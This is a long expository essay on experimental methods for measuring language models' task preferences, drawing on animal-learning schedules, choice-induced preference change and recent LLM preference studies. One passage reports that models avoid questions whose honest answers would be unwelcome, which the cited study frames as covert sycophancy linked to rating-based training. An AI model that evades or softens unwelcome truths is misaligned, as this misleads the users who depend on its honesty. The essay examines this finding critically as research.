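Human subjects understand instructions, so an experimenter can postpone the reward until they have made all their choices. Under random-lottery payment, a subject makes many choices and receives the result of one, drawn at random. The office worker could choose soup or curry for each of twenty days, then receive a single lunch for a randomly drawn day. She would make every choice before eating anything, so eating soup for one choice couldn't make her tired of it by the next. The method also prevents one reward from making another more valuable, as winning a right shoe would do for the matching left shoe.

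Random payment gives people a reason to answer honestly if switching to a more preferred option in any one question always improves the overall gamble. Economists call this condition monotonicity. It can fail if people treat all the questions as one large gamble and use one answer to offset the risk in another.

In *Separated Decisions*, Brown and Healy tested whether paying subjects for one randomly chosen question changes their answers. Each of twenty questions offered a choice between a safe gamble, with equal chances of $10 and $5, and a risky one that paid $15 or nothing. The chance of winning the $15 rose from 5 percent in question 1 to 100 percent in question 20. Some subjects knew that a random draw would decide which question counted for payment, and others knew from the start that only question 14 would. The two groups answered question 14 differently when all the questions appeared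 in one list. When each question appeared on its own screen, in random order, their answers did not differ significantly.

That null result doesn't rule out a small effect, but it fits earlier studies, where the only failures Brown and Healy found also involved lists. Subjects contradicted themselves more often with separate screens. Brown and Healy argue that the contradictions were already in people's preferences and that consistent answers to a list do not show consistent preferences. Their argument assumes that the payment rule doesn't change what people prefer, and they know of no way to test that without assuming that the answers are honest.

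### When the choice itself has an effect

One choice may affect the next even if nobody consumes anything in between. Since the 1950s, psychologists have reported that after people choose between two objects, they like the chosen one more and the rejected one less. In the standard experiment, a person ranks 15 objects, chooses between those ranked 7th and 9th, and ranks all 15 again. The spread is the number of places the chosen object rises plus the number the rejected one falls. Researchers took a positive spread as evidence that choosing had changed the person's preference.

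In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen pointed out that a positive spread can appear when no preference has changed, because rankings are imprecise. A person who ranks a Monet 7th and a Chagall 9th but picks the Chagall probably liked it more all along than the ranking suggested. The Chagall will therefore tend to rise in the second ranking, even if the choice had no effect.

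They show how large the error can be with an experiment on four-year-olds by Egan, Santos and Bloom. The children chose between two items, A and B, that they had rated equally, and then between the rejected B and a third item, C, with the same rating. They picked B 37 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent when the experimenters had given them A instead of letting them choose. A similar drop could appear even if rejecting B did not make it less attractive. If the ratings missed small differences, the three items could stand in six orders, and a child who chose A over B probably had one of three: ABC, ACB or CAB. B is ahead of C in only one of these, so children whose preferences never changed would pick B about a third of the time.

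To separate the two explanations, Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank 15 art prints twice. Half of them chose between their 7th and 9th prints after the first ranking, and the other half only after the second. The average spread was 2.20 places for those who chose between the rankings and 1.75 for those who had not yet chosen, but the difference was not statistically significant. The students made twelve choices and expected to receive only one of the prints they picked, so they may have felt little need to justify any single choice to themselves. In a second experiment, 100 students expected to receive whichever print they chose. The average spreads were 1.94 and 0.94, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). On these averages, selection alone could account for about 80 percent of the spread in the first experiment and half in the second, and the rest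 may be a real effect of choosing.

Other evidence suggests the effect is real. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi show that the theorem behind Chen and Risen's criticism is incorrect as stated, though it holds in a particular case. They also note that a positive spread occurs in blind-choice experiments, where people choose without seeing the options and so cannot reveal which one they already preferred.

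Experimenters can avoid the artefact by deciding in advance which two objects everyone will choose between. Selinger and Tapp (2018), in *On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm*, prove that the expected spread is then zero if no preferences change. Without a change, the two rankings are interchangeable, so swapping them leaves the expected spread the same. But swapping them also turns every rise into a fall and every fall into a rise, which reverses the sign of the spread. The expected spread must therefore equal its own negative, which means it is zero. The proof doesn't apply when the experimenter uses the first ranking to select the pair, because the two rankings are then used differently.

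Language models show a related effect. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick to its first answer when it could see that answer. The effect disappeared when the experimenters attributed the answer to a different model. In that condition, the model changed its answer in 33.2 percent of cases with the first answer visible and 31.3 percent with it hidden, rates that were not significantly different. Choices within one session therefore can't count as independent measurements of a model's preference unless the experimenter controls what the model sees of its earlier choices.

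## What would a fixed-exposure experiment on a language model look like?

When a language model picks a coding task, completes it, and picks again in the same session, its choices determine its exposure, much as a pigeon's pecks determine its rewards on a ratio schedule. Stubbs and Pliskoff fixed the ratio of their pigeons' rewards. An experimenter who wants to fix a model's exposure in the same way first has to decide what corresponds to the key, the grain and the session.

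| In the animal experiment | In a language model | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Key or lever | A label that the model writes to choose an option | Words have associations from training |
| Food | A task to do, or points that the software awards in text | Neither is certain to act as a reward |
| Amount eaten | Tasks completed, or tokens read and written | Nothing in the model fills up |
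| Timer | A count of turns | The model gives one reply per turn, so it has no rate of responding |
| Session history | The text in the context window | The model's own choices are part of that text |
| Life before the experiment | Pretraining and post-training | Outsiders rarely know what it contained |

The experimenter has to choose whether to count consumption in tasks or in tokens, because the two counts can differ. If a coding task takes 2,000 tokens and a summary takes 200, a model that has done four of each has used ten times as many tokens on coding as on summaries. Using tasks of the same length avoids the problem.

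### Do points work as rewards?

A message such as "You earned one point" is a reinforcer only if the model then picks the same option more often. Models can learn from payoffs without any change to their weights. In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) tested four models, including GPT-4, on bandit tasks, in which a player learns by trial which of several slot machines pays best. The machines were named with random letters, and after each round the software added the payoffs of both the chosen and the rejected machine to the prompt. The models chose the better machine about 75 percent of the time, well above chance.

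Later models do better. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek all outscored people on the Iowa Gambling Task. In this task, a player draws cards from four decks and has to discover that the decks with the biggest wins lose money overall. The task is famous, though, so the models may have learned how it works from their training data.

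The prompts that Hayes and colleagues used told the models to maximise their payoffs, whereas a hungry pigeon wants grain without being told to. Their results show that models can follow rewards when asked to. A model that pursues points under this instruction is doing what it was told, and points might have no effect without it. The safest way to measure a preference between tasks is to award equal points for both, so that the instruction favours neither.

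Hayes and colleagues also found that how much a payoff counts for can depend on what the model saw beside it. In one task, the first pair of machines paid about $15 and $18, and the second pair about $21 and $24. After training on these pairs, the models faced new combinations, such as the $18 machine against the $21 one. The $21 machine pays more, but it was the lower-paying machine in its training pair, while the $18 machine was the higher-paying one in its pair. Across all such choices in this task, a player who always maximised payoffs would pick the machine that had been the better of its pair 62.5 percent of the time. The models picked it 72 percent of the time, or 93 percent when the prompt stated which machine had paid more in each round.

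A simple learning rule described this behaviour well. It gives each payoff the value

v = (1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value,

where the absolute value places the payoff on a scale from 0 to 1 across everything the model has seen, and the relative value places it on such a scale within its own round. In this task payoffs ran from about $12 to $39, so $18 has an absolute value of 0.22 and $21 has one of 0.33. The $18 machine usually won its round, for a relative value of 1, and the $21 machine usually lost, for a value of 0. With ω at 0.13, the average that Hayes and colleagues estimated for the plain prompt, the $18 machine is worth 0.32 and the $21 machine 0.29. Even a small weight on the relative value is enough to reverse the order.

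The bias was significant in only two of the five tasks with the plain prompt, and in four with the explicit comparisons. But it also appeared in a model without post-training, so it does not depend on the model having been trained as an assistant. An experimenter could therefore create a preference for task P over task Q by letting a model sample P alongside something dull and Q alongside something attractive.

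Instructions can also override rewards. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026), in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, had four models current in January 2026 play rock–paper–scissors, choosing before each game whether to face Sam or Alex. For 40 games, one opponent gave the model a 70 percent chance of winning, a 15 percent chance of a tie and a 15 percent chance of losing. For the next 40, the other opponent was the better choice. Some prompts included a rule at the start, such as a remark that Sam was not very good at the game. All four models adjusted poorly to the reversal when they had received a rule. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast hardly adjusted, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were more flexible. Letting the models reason at length before answering made little difference.

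People behave similarly when someone has told them how a game works. In a preference experiment, one sentence in the prompt about which task is easier or more useful could outweigh everything the model encounters afterwards. The experimenter would then mistake obedience to that sentence for a strong preference.

### What a fresh session can and cannot undo

Starting a new session removes all of a model's earlier consumption, which no gap between doses can do for a rat. An experimenter can therefore run the same model from the same starting point a thousand times and change one detail each time. The experimenter can also measure a model's leaning in the middle of an experiment without leaving a record of the measurement in the session. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) read a model's confidence in its first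 answer from its token scores, then deleted that answer and continued. They point out that this is impossible with people, who remember what they have just said.

But each of the thousand sessions begins with the same weights, the internal numbers that training adjusted. If pretraining included far more text about code than about poetry, that imbalance can affect the model's choices in every session. More runs reduce the random error in the measurement but don't remove this influence. Like a thousand trials with one pigeon, a thousand runs of one model can't show what a subject with a different history would do.

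No published study appears to have run a dependent schedule or a concurrent-chains procedure on a language model, though a few have adapted other methods from animal experiments. *ImplicitMemBench* (2026) includes a form of classical conditioning that pairs a phrase with a user's complaints about long answers and later tests whether the model has become brief. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) uses the structure of a variable-ratio schedule, where rewards follow an unpredictable number of responses, but it measures how models react to a rare event, not whether they adjust their behaviour to get rewards.

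The closest existing experiment is on training. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) trained pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on a game that requires two answers, each A or B. One copy in each pair earned a reward 90 percent of the time when it answered B and then A, and 10 percent of the time otherwise. The other received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Animal researchers call this yoking. Using identical copies avoids a flaw in the animal version, where the two partners are different individuals and the timing of events suits the one that controls them.

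After training, Schulz cleared the prompt, kept only the weights, and had both copies learn a new version of the game. The copy whose rewards had depended on its answers learned faster in all eight pairs. But the copies in each pair had received equal rewards without getting equal practice. Those whose answers determined their rewards had produced the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, and the others in only 634. In a second experiment, Schulz therefore wrote all the answers in advance, so that both copies trained on the same answers and received the same number of rewards. One copy's rewards always followed a particular sequence, while the other's came at random. The copy with consistent rewards again learned a new task faster, this time in all 16 pairs.

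These were small models playing artificial games, and Schulz measured how quickly they learned, not what they preferred. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that rewards in training can have effects that persist when the context window is empty. In the first experiment, the faster learners started behind their twins on two of the four answer sequences that Schulz tested, so their answers at that point would not have revealed the difference. Schulz could isolate the effect of control only by training two initially identical copies. Someone who tests a finished commercial model has no twin with a different training history to compare it with.

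### How earlier choices influence later ones

A dependent schedule for a model would be easy to program. The software assigns the next reward to one of two labels at random and holds it until the model picks that label. Suppose a model picks the first label on 90 percent of turns. It needs about 1.1 turns to collect a reward assigned to the first label and 10 turns to collect one assigned to the second, for an average of 5.6 turns per reward. In 100 turns it collects about 18 rewards, nine from each label. The rewards are equal, but the context window contains 90 picks of one label and 10 of the other, and the model processes that entire record each time it chooses again.

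*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) measured the influence of such a record on yes-or-no judgements about code, online comments and meals. Each of 12 models judged an item either in a new conversation or after a series of earlier items whose verdicts were about 90 percent yes or 90 percent no. On average, the history made the more common verdict about five percentage points more likely. Five earlier items had as much effect as fifty, so keeping the session short does little to reduce the influence.

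The shift was about twice as large for items on which a model had sometimes changed its verdict even without a history. If the same is true of preferences, weak preferences are the easiest to distort. A history with equal numbers of yes and no verdicts still moved the models towards "no", so an experimenter can't assume that a balanced history is neutral. One weakness in the evidence is that Temkit could not classify about 7 percent of the answers, and the effect would almost disappear under the least favourable assumption about them.

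A record of past choices can also lead a model to vary its answers. *B-score* (2025) compares the answers models give in separate conversations with those they give when they can see their earlier answers. When asked for random choices, GPT-4o favoured some options in separate conversations but spread its choices evenly when it could see its earlier picks. A log of 90 picks might therefore make a model repeat itself if the question seems to call for consistency, or switch if it seems to call for variety.

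Seeing a single earlier choice can make a model more likely to repeat it. In an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Google's Gemma 3 12B answered questions about the latitude of cities, received advice from a fictitious second model, and answered again. It changed its answer in 32.5 percent of cases when the experimenters had hidden the first answer, and in 13.1 percent when they had left it visible. When the advice contained no information, the model never changed a visible answer.

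The model wasn't simply copying the recorded answer, however. In one easy task, the model chose the even number from a pair, and the experimenters replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the false answer in 74.5 percent of cases, compared with 8.8 percent for its real answer. This suggests that a false record of a choice has less influence when the model has a clear reason to answer differently.

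### Does choosing change a model's later ratings?

These experiments concern verdicts and facts. It is less clear whether choosing something makes a model rate it more highly, as psychologists have long reported for people.

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then told it to ignore the essay and rate him. The ratings shifted strongly towards the side the essay had taken. That could happen without any effect of choice, because text that praises someone makes further praise more likely. In a second study, they therefore ordered the model to write a particular essay in some prompts, and in others told it that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. The gap between the ratings after positive and negative essays was 3.2 standard deviations with an order and 4.2 with the nominal choice.

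So most of the effect appeared without any choice. Lehr and colleagues attribute the rest to something that functions like a human sense of self, though they do not claim that the model is conscious. They checked whether the model had written better essays when offered a choice, and essay quality did not explain the difference. But the two kinds of prompt also differed in wording, and it is hard to rule out that this influenced the ratings.

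*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the classic procedure of rating, choosing and rating again. Google's Gemma 2 played a study participant who rated three products on an eight-point scale, chose one of two to take home, and then rated all three again. The plain model's rating of the chosen product rose by an average of 0.20 points after a hard choice between similarly rated products, and by 0.02 after an easy choice. With 50 simulated participants in each condition, the difference of 0.18 is about as large as its standard error, so it is weak evidence of an effect.

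Other versions of the simulation had extra reasoning steps based on psychological theories, and their ratings rose by 1.18 to 1.55 points after a hard choice. Matyas and colleagues had adjusted these versions until they reproduced the human findings, so the results are weak evidence of how a model behaves without these additions and adjustments. Even the plain model's 0.20 may be too high, because the experimenters used the first ratings to decide which products to offer. Chen and Risen showed that this can produce a shift in ratings when no preference has changed.

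A language model allows a cleaner test, because the experimenter can write the model's choice for it. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, did this with yes-or-no questions in 22 open models. After a question such as whether chess is a sport, Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's own reply, and the model then answered a different question about chess. The two versions of the conversation differed by only one token, so that token must have caused any difference in the second answer. The model's existing opinion could not explain the difference, because Armstrong inserted the first reply regardless of what the model would have said.

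The inserted replies shifted the later answers, towards "yes" for some pairs of questions and towards "no" for others. Armstrong traced most of this effect to a single pattern in each model's internal activity, and removing that pattern left at most 17 percent of the effect. An experimenter with access to a model's weights might one day use this method to suppress the influence of earlier choices instead of balancing them. However, even a refined version had the side effect of changing how two of the models answered questions on their own, and nobody has yet applied the method to choices between tasks.

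### A design with the same history in every run

A model's choices become part of its exposure, so a schedule that depended on those choices would leave an important difference between sessions. Fixing the whole history is safer. To test whether a model prefers debugging short programs (task P) or summarising news reports (task Q), an experimenter could proceed as follows.

1. The experimenter invents two meaningless words, such as "velm" and "torb". In each run, the software decides at random which word stands for P and which for Q.
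2. The session opens with eight forced trials, four of each task. In each trial the software offers one word, the model's reply repeats it, and the corresponding task follows. The order varies between runs so that neither task usually comes last.
3. The software has assigned the rewards beforehand. Two of the four trials of each task earn a point.
4. The model doesn't perform these trials anew each time. The experimenter records them once and pastes the transcript into every run, changing only the words and the order of the trials.
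5. The software then offers both words together for the first time, listing them in random order. The model picks one, does that task, and the session ends.

The pick in step 5 corresponds to the first stage of a concurrent-chains procedure, and the task that follows corresponds to the second. The model has to do the task, so its pick has a consequence, but the session ends before the task can influence another choice. Fantino had to consider how the length of the first stage changed pigeons' preferences, but the experimenter doesn't have to here because the first stage is a single reply.

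Replaying a recording works with a model but not with a rat, which has to drink something to be exposed to it. Text that a model wrote and identical text that someone pastes in have the same effect on the next token, because the context window is the model's only record of the session. This equivalence fails if the model originally reasoned in hidden text that the transcript leaves out. A recording may also be unrepresentative. If the debugging in it goes badly, the model may avoid debugging for that reason, so the experimenter should make several recordings and check that they give similar results.

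Invented words stand for the tasks so that associations from training don't affect the choice. *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random* (Alonso, 2026) reports that 42 models did not choose at random between two everyday words, even though neither was meant to be correct. Meaningless words may still differ in appeal, so each word has to stand for each task equally often. The order of the options also matters. The learning rule that Hayes and colleagues fitted included a bias towards whichever slot machine the prompt listed first, and that bias alone would give the machine 76 percent of the choices.

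### Separating the preference from the label and the position

With two assignments of words and two orders, the experiment has four cells. The obvious measure is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of picking P to the probability of picking Q. At a temperature of 1, it equals the difference between the model's scores for the two options. Suppose the results are as follows, with the corresponding percentages in brackets.

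| Log-odds of picking task P | P listed first | P listed second |
|---|---|---|
| Word one stands for P | 2.0 (88%) | 1.0 (73%) |
| Word two stands for P | 1.4 (80%) | 0.4 (60%) |

The average of the four log-odds is 1.2. Each word stands for P in half the cells, and P comes first in half of them, so averaging cancels the effects of word and position. The preference for P is therefore 1.2 in log-odds, which corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)), or 77 percent. Because the rewards are equal, the reward term drops out of the matching equation, and the bias is exp(1.2), or about 3.3.

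The log-odds average 1.2 overall. They average 1.7 when P comes first and 0.7 when it comes second, so position adds or subtracts 0.5. They average 1.5 when word one stands for P and 0.9 when word two does, so the choice of word adds or subtracts 0.3. These three numbers reproduce every cell. The top left, for example, is 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.0.

An experimenter who ran only that cell would report that the model picks P 88 percent of the time. A model with no preference, but with the same leanings towards the first position and word one, would have log-odds of 0.8 there and pick P 69 percent of the time. Averaging percentages instead of log-odds would also introduce a small error, giving 75 percent instead of 77. The error grows when some of the percentages are close to 0 or 100.

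Real data are unlikely to be this regular. In this example, moving P from first to second lowers the log-odds by 1.0 whichever word stands for P. If the move lowered the log-odds by 1.0 with one word and 0.2 with the other, no single position effect would describe the results. The average would still be correct for these four versions of the question, but the experimenter would have less reason to expect the same answer from a fifth version.

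If the model's scores are not available, the experimenter has to estimate the log-odds from repeated choices. With 200 runs in each cell, the 95 percent confidence interval for the preference would run from about 74 to 80 percent. That interval reflects only the randomness of token sampling. A different pair of invented words or a different recording could change the result by more, so the experimenter should repeat the calculation for each pair and each recording and check how much the results vary.

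Two further variations would test whether the controls have any effect. In the first, the software awards points on three of the four P trials and one of the four Q trials, and reverses this in other runs. If points act as rewards, with a sensitivity of about 0.8 as is typical in animals, the log-odds should differ between the two arrangements by 2 × 0.8 × log 3, or about 1.8. If the log-odds don't differ, the points did not act as rewards, so making them equal had no effect as a control.

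The second variation keeps the points equal but forces six trials of P and two of Q in some runs, and the reverse in others. Suppose the log-odds of choosing P rise from 1.2 to 1.5 after six P trials and fall to 0.9 after two. Recent exposure then has a modest influence, and the model still prefers P after doing Q three times as often. If the log-odds instead moved to 3.2 and −0.8, the model would prefer whichever task it had done more often, and the 77 percent figure would be specific to runs with four trials of each task.

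## What do models choose when they must do the task they pick?

Researchers disagree about whether an answer to an imaginary dilemma can reveal a preference. In *Alignment Revisited* (2025), Gu, Wang and Han assume that it can. They put 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and treated the answers as stated preferences. They then turned the same issues into concrete scenarios and treated the models' choices as revealed preferences. GPT, for example, agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. When the prompt put it in control of an autonomous car, it chose to swerve into one person to save five pedestrians, but refused to swerve into two.

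Gu and colleagues counted that refusal as a deviation from GPT's principle. On average, moving from the general question to the scenarios changed the probability of choosing a principle by 0.37 for GPT and 0.36 for Gemini. They left Claude out because it stayed neutral in about 84 percent of its answers to the general questions. They also calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, as 0.70 for GPT and 0.42 for Gemini, and concluded that context alters GPT's internal reasoning more. But the divergence is calculated from the same choice frequencies as the simple difference, so it provides no further evidence about reasoning. For the same change in probability, it is also larger when the starting probability is close to 0 or 1. A move from 95 percent to 65 produces more than twice the divergence of a move from 50 to 80.

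Many of the deviations are not contradictions either. Someone can accept one death to save five people and still reject two deaths. In another scenario, GPT chose the better-looking partner when cast as Peter and the higher earner when cast as Kate. Since GPT would not date either partner, these choices show which partners it predicts men and women would choose, and they may well reflect a stereotype.

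Wang and colleagues reject this study because its choices had no consequences for the models. In their own experiment, they had each model write "A" or "B" on the first line of its reply and then do the task it had picked. They compare this to economic experiments that pay people according to their choices, so that people do best by choosing honestly. The comparison works if a model cares which task it does. Experimenters can assume that people want money, but this experiment is meant to find out whether models care about tasks. Two of the three prompts also asked which option the model would prefer, so the replies to those prompts were stated preferences as well as choices.

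### Turning choices into scores

The 20 models came from ten providers and ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each trial was a single choice with no earlier tasks in the context window, so a model could not have grown used to one kind of task during the experiment. To turn thousands of such choices into a ranking, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every option a score and assumes that only the difference between two scores matters. With a term for position, the probability that a model picks the option listed first is

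P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s1 − s2 + α))),

where s1 and s2 are the scores of the first and second options and α is the position bias. A positive α means that the model favours whatever comes first. The first option was always called A, so α also includes any leaning towards that letter. A computer searches for the scores that best fit all the choices together. Wang and colleagues added a small penalty for extreme scores, because otherwise an option that won every comparison would have an infinite score.

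They reported the scores in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, by multiplying the log-odds by 400/ln 10, or about 174. The task preference of 1.2 in the previous section's example would be about 208 points. Without position bias, an option that leads another by 200 points wins 76 percent of the time. A 400-point lead raises that to 91 percent, and a 600-point lead to 97 percent.

The points measure how reliably a model picks one option over another, not how strongly it prefers that option. A shopper who always buys the cheaper of two identical loaves would give it an extreme score, even if the difference is a penny. The Bradley–Terry method also assumes that all options can be placed on a single scale. If A is 200 points ahead of B, and B is 200 ahead of C, then A must be 400 ahead of C. The method cannot represent a language model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so Wang and colleagues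 counted such cycles separately.

Position bias was often larger than the preferences. On occupational tasks, Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 964 points towards the first option, so it would pick the first of two equally attractive tasks 99.6 percent of the time. If it preferred the second task by 200 points, it would still pick the first 98.8 percent of the time. Its choices therefore contain very little information about the tasks, even though the formula can subtract the bias. The bias can also change direction within a single model, as with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which favoured the second option by 284 points when it chose between questions and the first by 196 when it chose between occupational tasks. Models that reason before answering had smaller biases, averaging about 100 points in either direction. The average for models that did not reason was 230 points on questions and 417 on occupational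 tasks.

### Short tasks and tedious tasks

One experiment had models choose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. The three tedious tasks were converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals. The three creative tasks were writing crossword clues, one-sentence metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. For most tasks, the pairs ranged from 5 versus 10 items to 80 versus 160. The metaphor lists were shorter because each item takes more words. Each model made 900 of these choices.

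A model that picks the short list of Roman numerals may simply dislike long answers. Wang and colleagues therefore estimated how often each model chose the shorter version at a given output length, and compared tedious tasks with creative ones. Most models chose the short version more often when the task was tedious. This gap was larger in models that scored higher on a capability index combining several benchmarks. The correlation between the gap and capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason and 0.58 among the nine that did not reason, though the second figure is not statistically significant with so few models. The more capable reasoning models both avoided long tedious lists and chose longer creative ones.

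This is good evidence that the models are not just saving tokens. It is weaker evidence that they avoid tedium, because the two groups of tasks also differ in how easy they are to get wrong. A joke about what NASA stands for has no single correct answer, but a Roman numeral is right or wrong, and a list of 160 gives a model twice as many chances to make a mistake as a list of 80. The models also had to answer without showing any working. A model that had learned to avoid mistakes might therefore choose the shorter lists of conversions even if it had no aversion to boredom. Copying out a list of words would be a useful comparison, since it is at least as dull as sorting them and much harder to get wrong.

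### The questions built from free writing

In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Wang and colleagues took 180 questions from the website Quora, 20 in each of nine categories such as troubleshooting, factual lookup and relationship advice. They added a tenth category of 20 questions, which they called leisure. They paired the first question in each category with the first question in every other category, the second with the second, and so on. Ten categories form 45 pairs, so each model received 45 × 20 = 900 pairs of questions.

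Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to all other categories, often by hundreds of points. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting came next, while requests for recommendations and ethical judgements had strongly negative scores in all 20 models. The top and bottom categories were typically more than 600 points apart. Category rankings were also similar across models, with a median pairwise rank correlation of 0.79.

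To create the leisure questions, Wang and colleagues first told each model to write about anything it wanted, 20 times. Another model labelled 336 of the 400 resulting essays "contemplative", and memory and attention were the most common themes. Llama 3.3 70B then took essays and wrote questions that might have prompted them, in the casual style of Quora users. For instance, an essay on the hidden complexity of fungi became a question about what makes fungi so special.

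A leisure question is therefore one whose natural answer resembles what models write when nothing constrains them. Wang and colleagues interpret the result as a preference for leisure. But free writing shows which text a model is most likely to produce, and a model may pick a question because it is already likely to produce text that answers it. If so, the essays and the choices measure the same tendency, and we should expect them to agree. All 20 models saw the same leisure questions, so most of those a typical model saw were based on other models' essays. This does little to rule out the alternative explanation, because the models' essays were so alike.

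Whether ease of writing is a confound depends on the purpose of the measurement. It doesn't matter for predicting which question a model will pick. But someone who wants to know whether the model would be better off with more of the questions it picks needs to separate how attractive a topic is from how easy it is to write about. An experimenter with access to token scores could measure how probable each answer is under the model and compare only questions whose answers are equally probable. If the model still picked leisure questions more often, the probability of the answers alone would not explain the preference.

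The leisure questions also differ from the others in that a language model wrote them. A fair comparison would use the same procedure to turn ordinary helpful answers into questions, then test whether models also choose those over questions from real people. Without that control, some of the leisure effect may be a preference for machine-written text.

Models also may not generally choose contemplative writing when they have free time. When Wang and colleagues gave the same models a computer terminal and web access and told them they had some free time, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Leisure questions based on those sessions would look very different, and nobody has tested whether models would prefer them as strongly.

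### Unwelcome truths

Categories describe questions only crudely, so Wang and colleagues also used a larger set of 514 questions labelled on 15 features. They estimated how much each feature changed a question's score when the other features stayed the same. The percentages below are the chances that a model would pick a question with the feature over an otherwise similar one without it, calculated from the average effects.

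| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|
| A very helpful answer is possible | +204 | 76% |
| High risk that an answer causes harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Explicitly obscene | −463 | 7% |

The aversion to unwelcome truths, which Wang and colleagues call covert sycophancy, appeared in all 20 models and was much stronger than the aversion to harm. They argue that training on human ratings once taught models to flatter users, and that developers' efforts to stop the flattery left models with a tendency to avoid awkward questions.

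One weakness of these figures is that each model labelled the questions itself. A model that dislikes a question for some other reason may be more inclined to label its honest answer unwelcome, in which case the dislike caused the label. Wang and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they repeated the analysis with the most common label across all 20 models, so this effect can't fully explain the pattern. But the two sets of labels disagreed most on obscenity and unwelcome truths, which makes the exact figure of −310 uncertain.

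The evidence also doesn't justify calling this sycophancy. Every model could choose another question, and doing so deceives nobody. Showing sycophancy would require evidence that the same models soften their answers when they have no other question to choose. The models also preferred questions from people in distress, so they were not avoiding difficult conversations in general.

### Work the models did not finish

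The third experiment used GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic professional tasks. Wang and colleagues selected 20 tasks from each of nine industries and compared them across industries in the same way as the questions, for 720 pairs per model. Professional, scientific and technical work had positive scores. Real estate, retail, and finance and insurance had negative scores, while manufacturing and health care were near zero. Industry scores agreed less across models than question scores had, with a median rank correlation of 0.53.

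To save money, the software cut off each reply after 300 tokens, so the models only began the work. The limit is unlikely to have affected their choices much, because the models had no information about it and could not learn about it from earlier trials, each of which was a separate session. A more serious problem is that some tasks depended on reference files that, according to the prompt, "would be provided at the time of completion", and the models were instructed to focus on the description for now. A model could reasonably infer that it would not do the complete task yet, which makes this experiment more like the hypothetical choices that Wang and colleagues criticise.

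They also found that more capable models had stronger preferences and contradicted themselves less. Among the questions, the correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles was −0.67. Some of those cycles come from position bias. Suppose a model always picks the first option, and the software orders each pair at random. Three tasks make three pairs, which have eight equally likely patterns of results, two of them cycles. The model would therefore contradict itself on a quarter of all triples, the same rate as random choice, regardless of its preferences.

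When Wang and colleagues excluded models with a position bias of 200 points or more, the correlation for questions fell slightly, to −0.60. For occupational tasks it was only −0.25 and no longer significant. They prefer the results with every model included, because contradictory choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable for deciding whether to rely on a model's choices, but the filtered results are more informative for measuring preferences between tasks. On occupational tasks, the filtered results provide little evidence that capability makes preferences more coherent.

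Wang and colleagues suggest that many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. For example, developers have no obvious reason to teach a model to dislike real estate. But the researchers had no base models to compare, so they could not trace where any preference began or distinguish an emergent preference from an unplanned side effect of the training data.

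### Anthropic's own tests

Since Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic has reported its models' task preferences in system cards, the documents that describe how it tested a new model. The strongest preference it found in Opus 4 was against harmful tasks. Opus 4 also weakly preferred easy tasks to hard ones, and its choices did not noticeably depend on a task's subject or type.

In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, Anthropic used a much larger set of 3,600 tasks, all written by a language model. Of these, 3,170 were based on patterns in how people use Claude, and 430 were on unusual topics, including harmful requests and invitations to explore a topic of the model's choosing. Comparing every pair would have taken about 6.5 million trials, so Anthropic ran a 50-round Swiss tournament, which pairs tasks with similar records in each round. Each task appeared once per round, for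 a total of 90,000 trials. In the prompt, Anthropic told the model that the choice was entirely up to it and asked it to complete the task it preferred.

Helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty, as judged by another language model, best predicted the choices. Mythos Preview's preferences were more closely related to difficulty than those of the three other Claude models tested. It was also the only one with a statistically significant preference for tasks that gave it more agency. Difficult tasks in this set also tended to be novel and complex, so Anthropic interprets the result as a preference for substantial tasks over trivial ones. This fits the finding that capable models avoid long lists of conversions, and extends it to more varied tasks.

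Anthropic tested that interpretation by changing the tasks. Mythos Preview had ranked inventing new languages very highly. It ranked inventing systems of music, mathematics or ecology just as highly, but ranked the language task much lower when Anthropic reduced it to making a vocabulary list. Changing a task's complexity while keeping its topic the same gives stronger evidence than a correlation across thousands of tasks.

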